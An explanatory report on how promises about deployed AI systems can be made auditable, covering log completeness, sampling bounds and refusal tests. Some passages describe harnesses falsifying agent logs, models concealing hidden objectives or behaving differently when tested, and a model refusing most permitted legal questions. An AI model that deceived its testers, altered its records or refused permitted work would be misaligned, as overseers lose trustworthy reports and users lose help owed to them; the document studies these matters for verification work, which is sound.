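# Auditable claims about how deployed AI systems behave

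## What deployers promise and what makes a promise checkable

Organisations that offer AI systems to the public usually tell people how those systems will behave. A bank might state that its chatbot gives no investment advice, or a hospital that a nurse reads every message the software marks as urgent. A behavioural commitment is a public promise about what a system will or will not do. Some commitments describe an event that an outsider could look for in the right records. Others describe a quality, such as political neutrality, and two careful people could disagree about whether the system has it even after reading the same records. A commitment becomes an auditable claim when its maker specifies in advance which rule it refers to, which conduct it covers, which records are relevant and how those records lead to a verdict.

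### Who makes the promise, and about what

A chatbot can involve two organisations. The developer trains the underlying AI model, and the deployer puts a system built on a model into use and is accountable to users for it. Sometimes one company does both, but a great many products now use the same few models. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with limited human involvement) and found that nearly all relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families.

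The model is also only one part of what a user interacts with. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviews academic, regulatory and technical definitions and proposes that a model consists of trained parameters and their architecture, while a system adds other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. A behavioural commitment is about the deployed system, which also includes standing instructions, tools, filters and the office routine around the software. The difference between model and system can decide who is at fault. In a Chinese case the paper describes, a court convicted the makers of an application called AlienChat of producing obscene material. It blamed them rather than the underlying model because it found that the application's own components had drawn out the behaviour.

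European law divides the roles slightly differently. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which lists the definitions in the EU's AI Act, defines a deployer as any person or body, including a public authority, that uses an AI system under its own authority for more than private purposes. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A city that commissions a chatbot and brands it as its own could therefore be both provider and deployer.

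Commitments appear in several kinds of document. Users see the product page, which can carry legal weight because, under the AI Act, a system's "intended purpose" depends partly on the provider's promotional and sales materials. A usage policy sets out what a developer's customers may do with its model. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has rules for everyone, extra requirements for high-risk uses and guidelines for certain products such as consumer-facing chatbots. Under the high-risk requirements, according to Anthropic's *Usage Policy Update*, consumer-facing legal and financial uses need human oversight and a disclosure that AI is involved. The developer sets the oversight requirement, but the deployer has to provide the people. In system cards, developers report on a system's behaviour, risks and tests. Procurement answers, a vendor's written replies to a buyer's questions, can contain promises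 that the public never sees.

A developer's system card gives little information about a deployed system that someone else built later. Staufer and colleagues looked for public documents about 30 agents, rather than the models inside them. They found safety evaluations for only four of the agents, and 135 of 240 safety-related entries had no public information. They did not test the agents, so these figures measure disclosure, not safety. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose outside audits of the companies that develop the most capable models, and deliberately exclude companies that only deploy them. They still expect high-risk deployments to need their own assessments, and add that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model or system.

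### What has to be fixed in advance

When a promise is vague, whoever checks it has to invent the test. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, on matters such as security and research into social risks. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, found no criteria in the text that could be clearly met or failed, so they broke it into 30 yes-or-no indicators to score the 16 signatories. The average score was 53%. Some indicators were still vague because they kept the original wording, such as whether a company "empowers" its trust and safety teams. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had reached it.

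In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) defined verifiable claims as falsifiable statements whose likelihood of being true can be assessed with evidence and argument. They recommended ten mechanisms to support such claims, including third-party audits and secure hardware. They focused mainly on developers' claims about their own systems.

A more exact proposal, and one aimed at deployed systems, came in October 2026. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, start from a single public statement and work out what it needs before anyone can check it. In their teaching example a firm runs an agent that emails documents, and the firm states that "a person approves every external email". To make this auditable, the firm has to specify four elements:

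- Policy and version: the rule the system should follow, in the wording in force at the time. Here it is policy P-7, version 3. Every external email with an attachment needs a permission that names the recipient and the file, and a signed-in person must have approved that permission beforehand.
- Actions and period: the conduct the claim covers. Here, emails with attachments that the agent sent to outside addresses from 1 to 31 March 2026.
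- Obtainable records with named writers: the agent's own log, the log of permissions kept by an authorization server, and the log of deliveries kept by the mail gateway.
- Decision rule: which evidence leads to which verdict. Here, the gateway's log, if complete, establishes what went out, and each delivery needs a matching permission on the server.

The version of an AI system matters because these systems change often. Brundage and colleagues warn in their 2026 paper that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to expire once the assumptions behind them no longer hold. Trust in a record also depends on who wrote it and who could have altered it.

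The auditable version of the promise covers less than the original, which applied to every external email. It leaves out emails without attachments, allows one approval for a whole batch, and covers only a single month. A deployer could abuse this by narrowing a promise until it is easy to keep while leaving the broad version on the product page. The remedy is to publish both versions side by side, so that readers don't mistake a verdict on the narrow claim for a verdict on the broad one.

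Many product pages carry some version of the claim "our agent is safe". Zhao and colleagues point out that this claim fails the definition regardless of what is in the records. Even if the firm hands over every log it has, the auditor has no policy defining which acts are unsafe and no period to search. The auditor therefore can't tell which logs matter, and there is no agreed threshold at which a bad entry would make the claim false. An auditor who supplied a definition of safety would be testing their own claim rather than the firm's.

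A claim that has all four elements can receive one of three verdicts. A claim that every action within its scope met a policy is contradicted if the records establish that one genuine action in scope broke the policy. If the breach is a missing item, such as a permission, the log that should hold it must be complete for the relevant time. The claim is supported if there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope and that each action conformed. Otherwise, the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

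In the email example, one message went to a press address after somebody clicked a confirmation in the chat window, but the server's complete log held no permission for it. That one email contradicts the claim for March. Another message also lacked a visible permission, but the firm had lost the server's log for that hour in a storage migration. A permission may have existed, so the verdict on that message is undecidable, and the lost log counts as a separate failing.

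Without the third verdict, "undecidable", an audit can mistake a company's silence for bad conduct. Wang and colleagues gave a company 0 on an indicator whenever their search found no sufficient public documentation, whatever the reason. Eleven of the 16 companies scored 0% on protecting model weights, the trained parameters that a thief could copy. Some may have had poor protection, while others may have had good protection but kept quiet about it for security reasons, a possibility Wang and colleagues raise. The scoring is a reasonable measure of openness, but many of those zeros would have to become "undecidable" if it were used to judge conduct.

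### The debt to accountancy

Auditors applied this reasoning to other subjects before AI. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), a standard for the accounting profession from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), governs assurance engagements on matters other than past financial information, such as a company's contribution to sustainable development. Each engagement involves at least three parties: the party responsible for the matter, the practitioner who examines it, and the intended users of the practitioner's conclusion. For a city's chatbot, these would be the city, the auditor and the residents.

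Before accepting such a job, the practitioner must establish, among other things, that suitable criteria exist and that the necessary evidence should be obtainable. If either condition is not met and the problem can't be fixed, the practitioner must decline unless the law requires the work. Suitable criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Criteria are reliable if different practitioners would get reasonably consistent results with them in similar circumstances. The IAASB also excludes "vague descriptions of expectations" as criteria, which rules out "our agent is safe". If suitable criteria exist for only one aspect of a matter, the practitioner may examine that aspect alone, but may then need to make clear in the report that it does not cover the rest.

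Zhao and colleagues borrow this structure. Their policy and version serve as the criteria, the actions and period as the subject matter, and the records as the evidence. They leave out sampling, the auditor's independence and materiality, and they do not offer their verdicts as professional assurance opinions. In judging materiality, an accountant considers whether an error is serious enough to influence the people relying on the report. The email rule has no such threshold, so one unapproved attachment makes the claim fail for all of March. That may be stricter than anyone wants for a chatbot that holds thousands of conversations a week. The four elements do not require this strictness, since a deployer can write a tolerance into the decision rule, provided it does so before seeing the results.

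The method is new, and Zhao and colleagues state that they have not tested it. They do prove some limits on what records can support, within a simplified model of record-keeping. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026), a study of how organisations should document contested decisions, already relies on one of those results. The main reasons to use the definition are that it builds on an older practice and that it quickly exposes the gaps in an ordinary promise.

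### A city and its chatbot

In this invented example, a city's housing office runs a chatbot that answers residents' questions about housing benefit, which helps low-income tenants pay their rent. The office pays a commercial developer for access to a model. It has added a system prompt (the standing instructions a deployer gives a model before any user writes to it), a search tool over the city's benefit rules, a filter on outgoing answers, and a queue through which caseworkers can take over a conversation. The city is the deployer, and it is accountable to residents for the whole system, including the parts it bought.

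The office's web page carries eight promises. The table gives them as published and marks what each one lacks.

| Promise | Policy and version | Actions and period | Records and writers | Decision rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The assistant does not give individual legal advice." | Partial: "advice" undefined, no version | Partial: all answers, no dates | Missing | Partial: one instance breaks it, but no way to judge an instance |
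| "Urgent eviction cases go to a caseworker." | Partial: "urgent" undefined, no time limit, no version | Partial: eviction cases, no dates | Missing | Missing |
| "We serve English, Spanish and Vietnamese speakers equally." | Missing | Partial: three languages, no dates | Missing | Missing |
| "We publish every change to the assistant's prompt." | Partial: "change" undefined, no version | Partial: all changes, no start date | Partial: a public list, which the city alone writes | Partial: one unpublished change breaks it |
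| "You can contest any answer." | Partial: no reviewer, no deadline, no version | Partial: all answers, no dates | Missing | Missing |
| "The assistant is candid about what it does not know." | Missing | Partial: all answers, no dates | Missing | Missing |
| "The assistant is politically neutral." | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| "The assistant reflects our community's values." | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |

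The column for records is almost empty, partly because of contracts. The caseworkers' queue belongs to the city, but the developer may hold the record of which model version answered on a given day. Zhao and colleagues advise buyers to ask vendors who writes each record and whether the buyer or its auditor can obtain it. If a city doesn't ask before signing, its promise may depend on a log it has no right to see.

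Other gaps are decisions nobody has made. The office could settle this week whether "urgent" means a court date within ten days, and whether a caseworker must reply within the hour. Equal service is harder to settle because the office has to choose what to compare, such as correct answers or waiting times, and how large a difference to tolerate. Candour could mean how an answer is worded or how often confident answers turn out wrong, and an assistant might do well on one and badly on the other.

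The office would have to define "neutrality" and "community values" before it could choose any records. It would then have to defend its test as a measure of what it had defined, a problem researchers call construct validity. It is also unclear whether these two promises concern individual answers, the pattern across thousands of answers, or how the office set up the system.

Filling every cell would make a promise checkable, but not necessarily useful. If the housing office defined an urgent case as one where the bailiffs arrive tomorrow, it could easily pass an audit while failing most of the tenants who need help. The IAASB treats specially written criteria as unsuitable if they produce a report that misleads its intended users, and considers it desirable for those users or the party commissioning the work to acknowledge that the criteria are suitable. The housing office therefore has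 a reason to show its definition of "urgent" to tenants and their advisers before the audit begins.

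## What records, tests and proofs can and cannot establish

Once a deployer has defined what a claim means, the verdict on it depends on the evidence. Records show what a system did, tests show what it does under conditions the tester chose, and proofs establish what a piece of software must do if certain assumptions hold. Many of the problems with claims about AI come from offering one kind of evidence when the claim needs another.

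### One claim in five states of evidence

Zhao and colleagues consider their March email claim in five invented states. State C involves an unapproved press email, and state D involves an email affected by a lost server log.

| State | What the auditor has | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| A | The agent's configuration, with an approval step switched on | March claim undecidable |
| B | One email on which the agent's log, the permission server and the mail gateway agree | This email complied; March claim still open |
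| C | One delivered email, a click in the chat window, and no permission in a complete server log | This email broke the policy; March claim contradicted |
| D | One email with no visible permission, and a lost hour of the server's log | This email undecidable |
| E | A signed agent log with three emails, and a gateway log with four | Fourth email undecidable |

State A provides only the agent's configuration, which contains no emails, so it can't establish what happened in March. It does show that the agent could write to any outside address, although its task involved only one outside lawyer. A vendor who answers a question about approvals with a screenshot of the settings page is providing only State A evidence.

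State B shows some of the work behind one good finding. The server logged the approval at 10:02:11. Four seconds later, the gateway logged the delivery to the same recipient with a matching hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file, which changes if the file does). Someone still has to match every other March delivery in the same way.

In the agent's own log, the emails in States C and D look much the same, since neither entry lists a permission. The auditor can tell them apart only from the server's log. Even in State C, the auditor can establish only that the policy required a permission and that none existed. Whoever clicked the confirmation may well have wanted the email to go out.

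In State E the agent's log passes every technical check, yet the gateway delivered one more email than the log contains. The agent may have sent it by an unlogged route, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. No permission matches the email, but the auditor can't call it a breach without knowing the agent sent it. In future, the gateway should record which program sent each message.

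### Why contradiction is easier than support

To reach these verdicts, Zhao and colleagues assume that the audited party writes its own records and may leave actions out, but never logs an action it did not take. They also assume that an independent writer, such as the gateway, accurately records whatever passes through it. A "world" is any complete history that fits these assumptions. A rule for reaching verdicts is "sound" if it never returns "supported" when the claim is false or "contradicted" when it is true.

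The first result, the same-records lemma, concerns two worlds that leave identical records, where the claim holds in one and fails in the other. A sound rule must return "undecidable" in both. Its input is the same in both worlds, so its answer must be the same too, and answering that the claim holds or that it fails would be wrong in one of them.

Suppose an agent's log lists two emails, both sent with permission. The agent may have sent only those two, or it may also have sent a third without permission and left it out of the log. The log is the same in both cases, so an auditor cannot tell from it which one happened. The auditor can find out by also checking the email gateway's log, which would include the third email because it would have gone through the gateway.

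The lemma explains why contradicting a claim and supporting it require such different evidence. One proven breach makes the claim false, whatever the records leave out. Supporting it requires records that would have revealed any breach, so a thousand compliant entries are not enough if a breach could have gone unrecorded. An honest deployer may therefore never get a "supported" verdict, simply because it didn't arrange for a second record.

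Approvals have the same problem. If the only evidence that a person approved an action comes from the agent's own interface, the same records could exist even if nobody approved it.

How much a second set of records can establish depends on how independent its writer is of the party being audited. In the email example, the gateway belongs to another team in the same firm. That is independent enough for an audit of the team running the agent, but the evidence is much weaker if an outsider suspects the whole firm. Brundage and colleagues, in their 2026 proposal for auditing leading AI companies, define four levels of assurance. An auditor could rule out materially significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and they consider the top two not yet feasible. A housing office has the same problem on a smaller scale if its gateway logs come from the city's own IT department.

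### Intact logs and complete logs

The "tamper-proof" logs that vendors sometimes offer as a solution to these problems can protect integrity, meaning that nobody has changed the entries since they were written, but they cannot establish completeness, because unlogged events have no entries to protect. The usual technique is a hash chain, in which each entry includes a hash of the one before. Anyone who later edits an old entry breaks every link after it unless they recompute the rest of the chain, and an outside party can detect that by keeping a copy of a recent hash. A digital signature also protects integrity and adds evidence of who supplied the entries. The signed log in State E could be intact and still be missing an email.

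Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested this on a harness, the software that runs an AI agent, passes messages between the model and its tools, and writes the log. They gave a coding harness named aider a hash chain over its own log and then made it falsify entries. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model never produced. The hash chain flagged none of the 28 faults. A separate process had kept a ledger of what passed between the harness and the model. Comparing the ledger with the log exposed all 28 faults, because the omitted replies appeared only in the ledger and the invented sentences only in the log.

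The result of 0 out of 28 was nearly guaranteed, since the harness computed its chain over whatever it wrote. In one of the harder and more informative tests, Dai and colleagues fixed all their comparison rules before the records existed. The two-way comparison found 64 of 66 planted alterations, and the check for invented or changed material flagged none of 84 unaltered records. In an earlier round, that check flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records, and the number fell to one only after the researchers had read the records and added exemptions.

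Logs can also be incomplete when nobody has planted a fault. SWE-agent, another coding harness, accepts only one tool call per reply. When the model sent several, the harness rejected the reply, prompted the model again, and logged neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, its logs lacked tool calls on 19 of 28 runs. The logs looked orderly, and the researchers noticed the missing calls only because they had the ledger. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined keeps a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

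Careful reading doesn't reliably detect altered logs. An AI model asked to spot them flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the clean ones. Groups of three human readers, deciding by majority vote, caught 37% of the altered logs and wrongly flagged 10% of the clean ones.

A second record can also contain false information. In 14 runs, the researchers had a harness falsify what the model saw as well, by changing any failed software test to a pass, so the ledger of messages also recorded a pass. A separate log of the test program's exit code revealed the change in all 11 runs where a test failed. Whoever runs the ledger could also rewrite it. To check for this, the researchers retrieved the model provider's stored copies of 708 calls, and all of them matched the ledger exactly. All these results come from five coding harnesses on tasks of at most seven minutes, so the detection rates may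 not apply to a public chatbot.

The model's developer receives every request the housing office's chatbot sends to the model and returns every reply, so its copies could serve as a second record if it keeps them and the contract gives access. The office filters replies after the developer returns them, so these copies might differ from what residents read. To establish what residents read, an auditor would need transcripts saved by residents or by a separately run web server.

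### What a clean sample is worth

Nobody can read every conversation a busy chatbot has, so many claims must rely on a sample. A sample can put an upper bound on the failure rate, but it can't show that the rate is zero. If a system fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, so the bound is about 3/n. Three hundred trials without a failure therefore support the claim that the system fails less than 1% of the time, while a claim of less than 0.1% takes about 3,000.

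*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the exact figures as 299 and 2,995 and applies the arithmetic to published safety tests. If a model passes all 520 prompts in one widely used set, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57%, but a model that fails once in a thousand prompts would still pass them all 59% of the time. Even a failure rate "under 1%" could mean almost 30 failures a week if the housing chatbot held 3,000 conversations in that time.

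A single failure does not settle whether a claim about a failure rate is true. Kaur compares failure rates of 1% and 0.5%. Over 520 prompts, a 1% rate would produce about five failures on average, and a 0.5% rate between two and three. Observing no failures favours the lower rate by a factor of about 14. Observing exactly one still favours it by a factor of about 7, although that failure would refute a claim that the system never fails.

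The formula needs independent trials, and test prompts are seldom independent. Testers tend to write a few templates and paraphrase them, so if one version passes, its siblings probably will too. The standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each family and ρ is the correlation within it. With 25 paraphrases per family and a correlation of only 0.1, 300 prompts carry roughly the information of 88, and the bound rises from 1% to about 3.4%. (Kaur treats this correction as an approximation.)

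A reported failure rate also depends on what counts as one trial. Anthropic sampled five responses from its Claude 2 model to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a reference refusal. Users receive individual responses, but as Kaur points out, the share of responses that were harmful can't be calculated from those figures.

Sampling is impractical for very rare failures. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that certifying a failure rate of one in a billion would take about three billion runs without a failure. If mathematical analysis of the code rules out failure for some of the inputs, testers need to sample only the rest, and the number of runs falls in proportion. A proof covering 99% of inputs would reduce three billion runs to 30 million.

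In the housing chatbot, proof could cover the ordinary software around the model. A programmer could prove that every message tagged "urgent" enters the caseworkers' queue, but would have to test whether the model tags the right messages.

### Whether the tests resemble real use

A bound from a test applies only to the kind of input in the test, so extending it to real use requires assuming that the two are alike. Kaur describes the extreme case, where all the failures occur on inputs that the test almost never includes, and a clean result therefore puts no limit on failures in use. For example, a chatbot might correctly handle 3,000 clear questions written by office staff and fail only when a frightened tenant pleads with it.

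Kaur also compared prompts from two well-known safety tests with 9,089 real user queries. On a scale of text similarity, the two tests' prompts scored about 0.18 against each other and below 0.06 against the user queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show whether the tests resemble real attacks.

The housing office could avoid much of this problem by drawing its sample at random from the month's actual conversations. The result would then depend again on how complete the log is. If the log is missing 2% of conversations and the sample puts an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate among the rest, the overall failure rate could be nearly 3%, because every missing conversation might have been a failure.

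Applying a developer's test results for a model to somebody else's product is a bigger leap. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) write deployed behaviour as B = f(M, S, C). M is the model's trained weights. S is the scaffolding: the system prompt, memory, search, interface and tools. C is the context, including who the users are, what they want and who supervises. Evaluating M alone can't determine B unless S and C stay fixed or make no difference.

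Vishwarupe and colleagues give the example of two clinical tools built on the same model. One answers a question about a drug interaction straight away, while the other has instructions to ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies first. No test of the shared model could reveal this difference. They therefore want people who make a claim to specify whether it is about the model itself, single responses to fixed inputs, whole interactions, or a deployment with its workflow and oversight, and to support it with evidence from that same level.

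Most evidence comes from single responses. Two trained coders read the documentation of 16 benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) and scored each on eight aspects of interaction, from 0 for absent to 2 for explicitly measured. All 16 scored zero on whether an answer helps the user to check it, and 15 scored zero on whether the user can steer how the model works. The eight aspects come from research on human-computer interaction, and the authors accept that researchers from another tradition would have chosen differently. Still, a housing office couldn't use these benchmarks to find out whether tenants can check an answer.

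The researchers then ran three models under four system prompts and had coders score 180 transcripts without knowing which prompt had produced them. One prompt told the model to state its confidence and assumptions and to suggest ways to check the answer. With that prompt, Claude Opus 4.7's average score for helping users check answers rose from 0.42 to the maximum of 2.00. GPT-4o stayed at 0.33. Llama 4 Scout scored 0.50, down from 1.25 with no special instructions, though the differences between its scores under the four prompts were not statistically significant.

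The experiment is small, with 12 relevant conversations per model and prompt, and it varied only the system prompt, not the users or the oversight. It still shows that the same instructions can affect models differently. The paper also suggests that evidence from a lower level gives an upper bound for claims at a higher one. If that refers to measured behaviour, Claude is a counterexample, because it scored far higher with the scaffold than without it. A model's score isn't a reliable upper or lower bound for the product's, so the office has to test the chatbot that residents use.

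### Hidden objectives and ordinary promises

Even good tests of the right system can't establish some claims. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that tests of a model's output can establish that it has a capability, or put bounds on its bias and robustness, but can't establish that it has no hidden objective and isn't deceiving its testers. The same-records lemma applies here, with test results in place of email logs, because a model that conceals an objective during testing produces the same results as a model that has none.

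Seth and Sankarapu propose adding evidence from inside the model, such as linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. In one set of experiments they cite, probes caught 95 to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Outside auditors rarely have the access needed to run such probes, and Seth and Sankarapu don't think the methods are mature enough to settle these claims on their own. For narrower claims with moderate stakes, they think output tests are often adequate. Those tests still need enough trials, since Kaur calculates that showing a failure rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure.

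Most of what deployers promise concerns a system's conduct, which is easier to audit than its motives. One example is "The assistant gave no individual legal advice in March." A hidden objective that never affected an answer that month would not break this promise. An auditor can check the promise without knowing the model's motives, given a complete record of the month's answers and a way to recognise legal advice.

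Records of a model's past conduct are weak evidence for a promise about its future conduct if the model behaves differently once some rare condition arises. Test results are also weaker evidence if the model can tell a test from real use. Sampling real conversations helps with this second problem because the auditor can then judge how the model behaves in actual use. Some promises are about motives. No number of transcripts can support a company's claim that its shopping assistant "has no hidden agenda", although one incriminating instruction in the system prompt could contradict it.

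### The objection that checkable claims are too narrow

A critic could still argue that auditing such claims backfires. A checkable claim is narrower than the promise behind it, so a deployer that knows what the auditor will check can work on that and neglect the rest. For example, the email firm could tell its agent to paste documents into the body of a message instead of attaching them. The claim covers only emails with attachments, so the firm's record would improve even though its staff approved less of what the agent sent.

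Seth and Sankarapu expect any verification procedure, including the kind they propose, to create pressure to pass it. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a reporting form with a row for the scope of the claim, where "not measured" is an acceptable answer. They acknowledge that a company could use that answer strategically, but argue that readers would at least see a broad claim next to a row marked "not measured".

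Publishing both versions side by side is part of the answer, but readers also need to know how much the rewrite leaves out. The firm could report how many emails without attachments the gateway delivered. If 400 emails in March had attachments and 9,000 did not, readers would know that the verdict covers only about 4% of them. If the second figure jumped after the firm published its claim, they would have reason to ask why. The vague promise, "a person approves every external email", does not protect readers in this way, because a firm can neglect nearly anything under it and argue about the wording later.

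A deployer is less able to prepare its system for a specific test when someone else keeps the prompts secret, and it can still publish its decision rule, sample size and threshold. Kaur recommends that independent bodies hold such prompts under controlled access. Preparing for a random sample of real conversations is even harder, because nobody knows in advance which ones the auditor will draw.

A list of exclusions only covers what its writers thought of. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to set their own measures instead of just confirming the ones a company has picked. An auditor can do this and still test a claim fixed in advance, as long as they report other findings separately. For example, an auditor who notices documents appearing in the body of emails can report that alongside the verdict on the claim about March.

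## Promises about refusals: evidence from controlled tests

The first of the housing office's eight promises is "The assistant does not give individual legal advice." An auditor can test this without waiting for residents to ask, by sending the chatbot some requests that the policy forbids and some that it allows. The violation rate is the share of forbidden requests that the chatbot answers. The over-refusal rate is the share of permitted requests that it declines. The auditor needs both because a chatbot that declined every request would have a violation rate of zero but be useless.

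Kereopa-Yorke, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *The Harness Is the Contract*, put 146 questions about regulated matters in South Australia, such as court procedure and housing, to ten models from five companies. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 97.3% of the questions, while GPT-5.4-mini refused 1.4%, or two questions. Only 16 questions called for a refusal, so GPT-5.4-mini answered at least 14 that it should have refused. Opus refused 52 of the 56 low-risk questions, all of which it should have answered. Opus would still have scored well on an audit that used only the 16 questions that called for a refusal.

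Those figures come from models with a generic instruction and no documents to search. The researchers then put the same models inside a wrapper that added written policy requirements, limited searches to a register of 951 government sources, and required each reply to state whether it was a refusal. The spread between the models shrank from 95.9 percentage points to 21.9, and Opus no longer refused any low-risk question. However, when the answer key marked a question for refusal, the wrapper could add an instruction to refuse unsafe requests. Low-risk questions never triggered that instruction, so the fall in over-refusal is more convincing than the gains on questions that called for a refusal.

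### Where the policy draws the line

The city will probably have to write the boundary itself. Chan points out in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that developers are unlikely to specify how a model should handle particular legal questions because their customers are so varied. Deployers know their field better and could publish their own specifications.

Existing regulations offer limited ready-made text for auditable claims about AI behavior. *BMMS* (Rhodes and Singer, 2026) describes a method for testing models against any written policy. Rhodes and Singer extracted 1,003 obligations from eleven documents and kept those that an assistant could obey or break in a single response. They kept 68.0% of the obligations in model specifications (developers' documents on how their models should behave) but only 25.4% of those in financial conduct rules, which mostly bind the firm rather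 than its software.

*Beyond Single-Policy* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) splits each rule for an organisation's chatbot into a trigger, a scope and an effect. In the city's case, the trigger is a resident asking about their own legal position. The scope is the part of the reply about that position, and the effect is that the assistant gives no opinion on it and names a free advice service. Without a defined scope, the assistant can end up refusing to answer the rest of the message too. For example, a tenant might write, "My landlord says I have to be out by Friday. Can he do that, and when will my benefit arrive?" The assistant should give the payment date and decline to judge the landlord's notice.

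Mixed requests like this one are common, and models handle them badly. Of 1,000 labelled cases from deployed chatbots, 47.6% involved more than one policy, and those cases went wrong about three times as often as the rest. Liu and colleagues then tested five models on invented company policies. Error rates were between 2.4% and 4.2% when a request involved one rule, and between 15.9% and 49.3% when the same rules applied together. They also tried 90 multi-rule requests on three municipal chatbots in public use, and judged 44 of the replies wrong. They chose hard requests, so residents may encounter errors less often. Even so, a test made up of single-rule questions would make the housing chatbot look more reliable than it is.

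Before testing, Liu and colleagues list what each reply must provide and what it must avoid. A reply fails if it omits something required or contains something forbidden, so the grader can use one list to catch both over-refusals and violations without having to work out how the rules combine.

The list also specifies how to count partial refusals, such as a reply that opens with "I can't give legal advice" and then gives it. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models refuse harmful requests, 17% of replies complied fully and another 4% complied in part. Non-compliance was 95% for requests about violent crime but only 47% for specialised advice, the category closest to the city's promise. A deployer that relies on the model's own training to refuse requests for such advice may find that the model often answers them.

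### Test items, repeats and cut-offs

A useful test set has plainly forbidden requests, plainly permitted ones, and many borderline cases on both sides. *DUET* (2026) includes a benchmark for business chatbots that tests refusal of direct violations, resistance to paraphrase, and over-refusal of legitimate questions. It combines the three because its researchers found no existing benchmark that measured them all in a single business setting.

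How well a model follows a rule can depend on how a request is worded. Rhodes and Singer test each rule with a direct request, a request inside a scenario, a boundary case and an adversarial version that applies pressure. On their compliance scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4o scored 0.213 lower on the adversarial version than on the direct one, while the scores of two Claude models hardly changed. A housing office that tested a model only with polite, direct questions could miss a drop of that size.

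Test questions can also give away their answers. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues discarded an earlier benchmark after finding that about 75% of its questions followed templates, and that "refuse" was the correct answer to every question built on the refusal template. A model could have scored well by recognising the template. Three AI judges checked the questions drafted for the replacement and rejected 47% of them.

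The number of items limits what a result can show. With only 16 forbidden questions, as in the South Australian test, even a perfect score is compatible with a violation rate of about 17%, by the same reasoning as the 3/n bound. Small sets can also produce effects that aren't there. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) compared how often models censored questions sensitive to the Chinese government and matching questions about Western countries. For one model, Kimi-K2, the difference was 88 percentage points with eight prompts of each kind but 9 points with 32 of each.

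Models' replies also vary from one run to the next, partly because of temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects word choice. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that single replies matched the overall result from several runs 98.7% of the time at temperature zero and 90.3% at temperature one. The study recommends at least three samples per prompt, but its models were small and larger ones may behave differently.

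Researchers often take a majority vote over the repeats, which suits a study of a model's usual behaviour but works less well for checking a promise to the public. If the chatbot gives legal advice on one attempt in three, a majority vote would count this as a refusal, even though a third of the tenants who ask get the advice. An auditor checking the city's promise should count individual replies, or fail a prompt if any of its repeats breaks the rule.

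The cut-off between pass and fail also needs to be set before the scores are known, because a deployer could otherwise choose one that gives the result it wants. In a test described below, OpenAI's grader scores each reply from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counts as compliant. If a 5 had also counted, the compliance rates would have been the same or higher.

### Published rules and actual conduct

Several groups have tested models against developers' own published rules. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) took 118 statements from documents by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, generated 20 prompts for each, and collected replies from 16 models. Its main measure, three-way consistency, is whether a developer's model follows the developer's rules, as judged by that same model. This is a low bar, because a model fails only when it judges its own replies to break the rules. Anthropic's model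 scored 0.816, OpenAI's 0.759 and Google's 0.64.

The gap of nearly 20% that Ahmed and colleagues highlight is between the best and worst developers. The shortfalls from full compliance were larger, at 18%, 24% and 36%. The Google figure has the weakest basis of the three because it uses 2022 rules for a research system called Sparrow, and Chan notes that it is unclear whether they still apply to Google's models. Ahmed and colleagues also chose prompts to produce a mix of compliant and non-compliant replies, so these shortfalls do not measure how often the models fail in ordinary use.

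In March 2026, OpenAI published its own test, *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026). It used 596 prompts, all everyday requests without tricks, covering 225 clauses of the OpenAI Model Spec. Each prompt had a short note on what compliance means in that situation. To check the notes, Guo and Wolfe wrote sample replies, had people label them as compliant or not, and investigated every case where the grader disagreed with the label. GPT-4o complied on 72% of prompts, GPT-5 Thinking on 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the prompts are not weighted by importance or by how often such requests occur.

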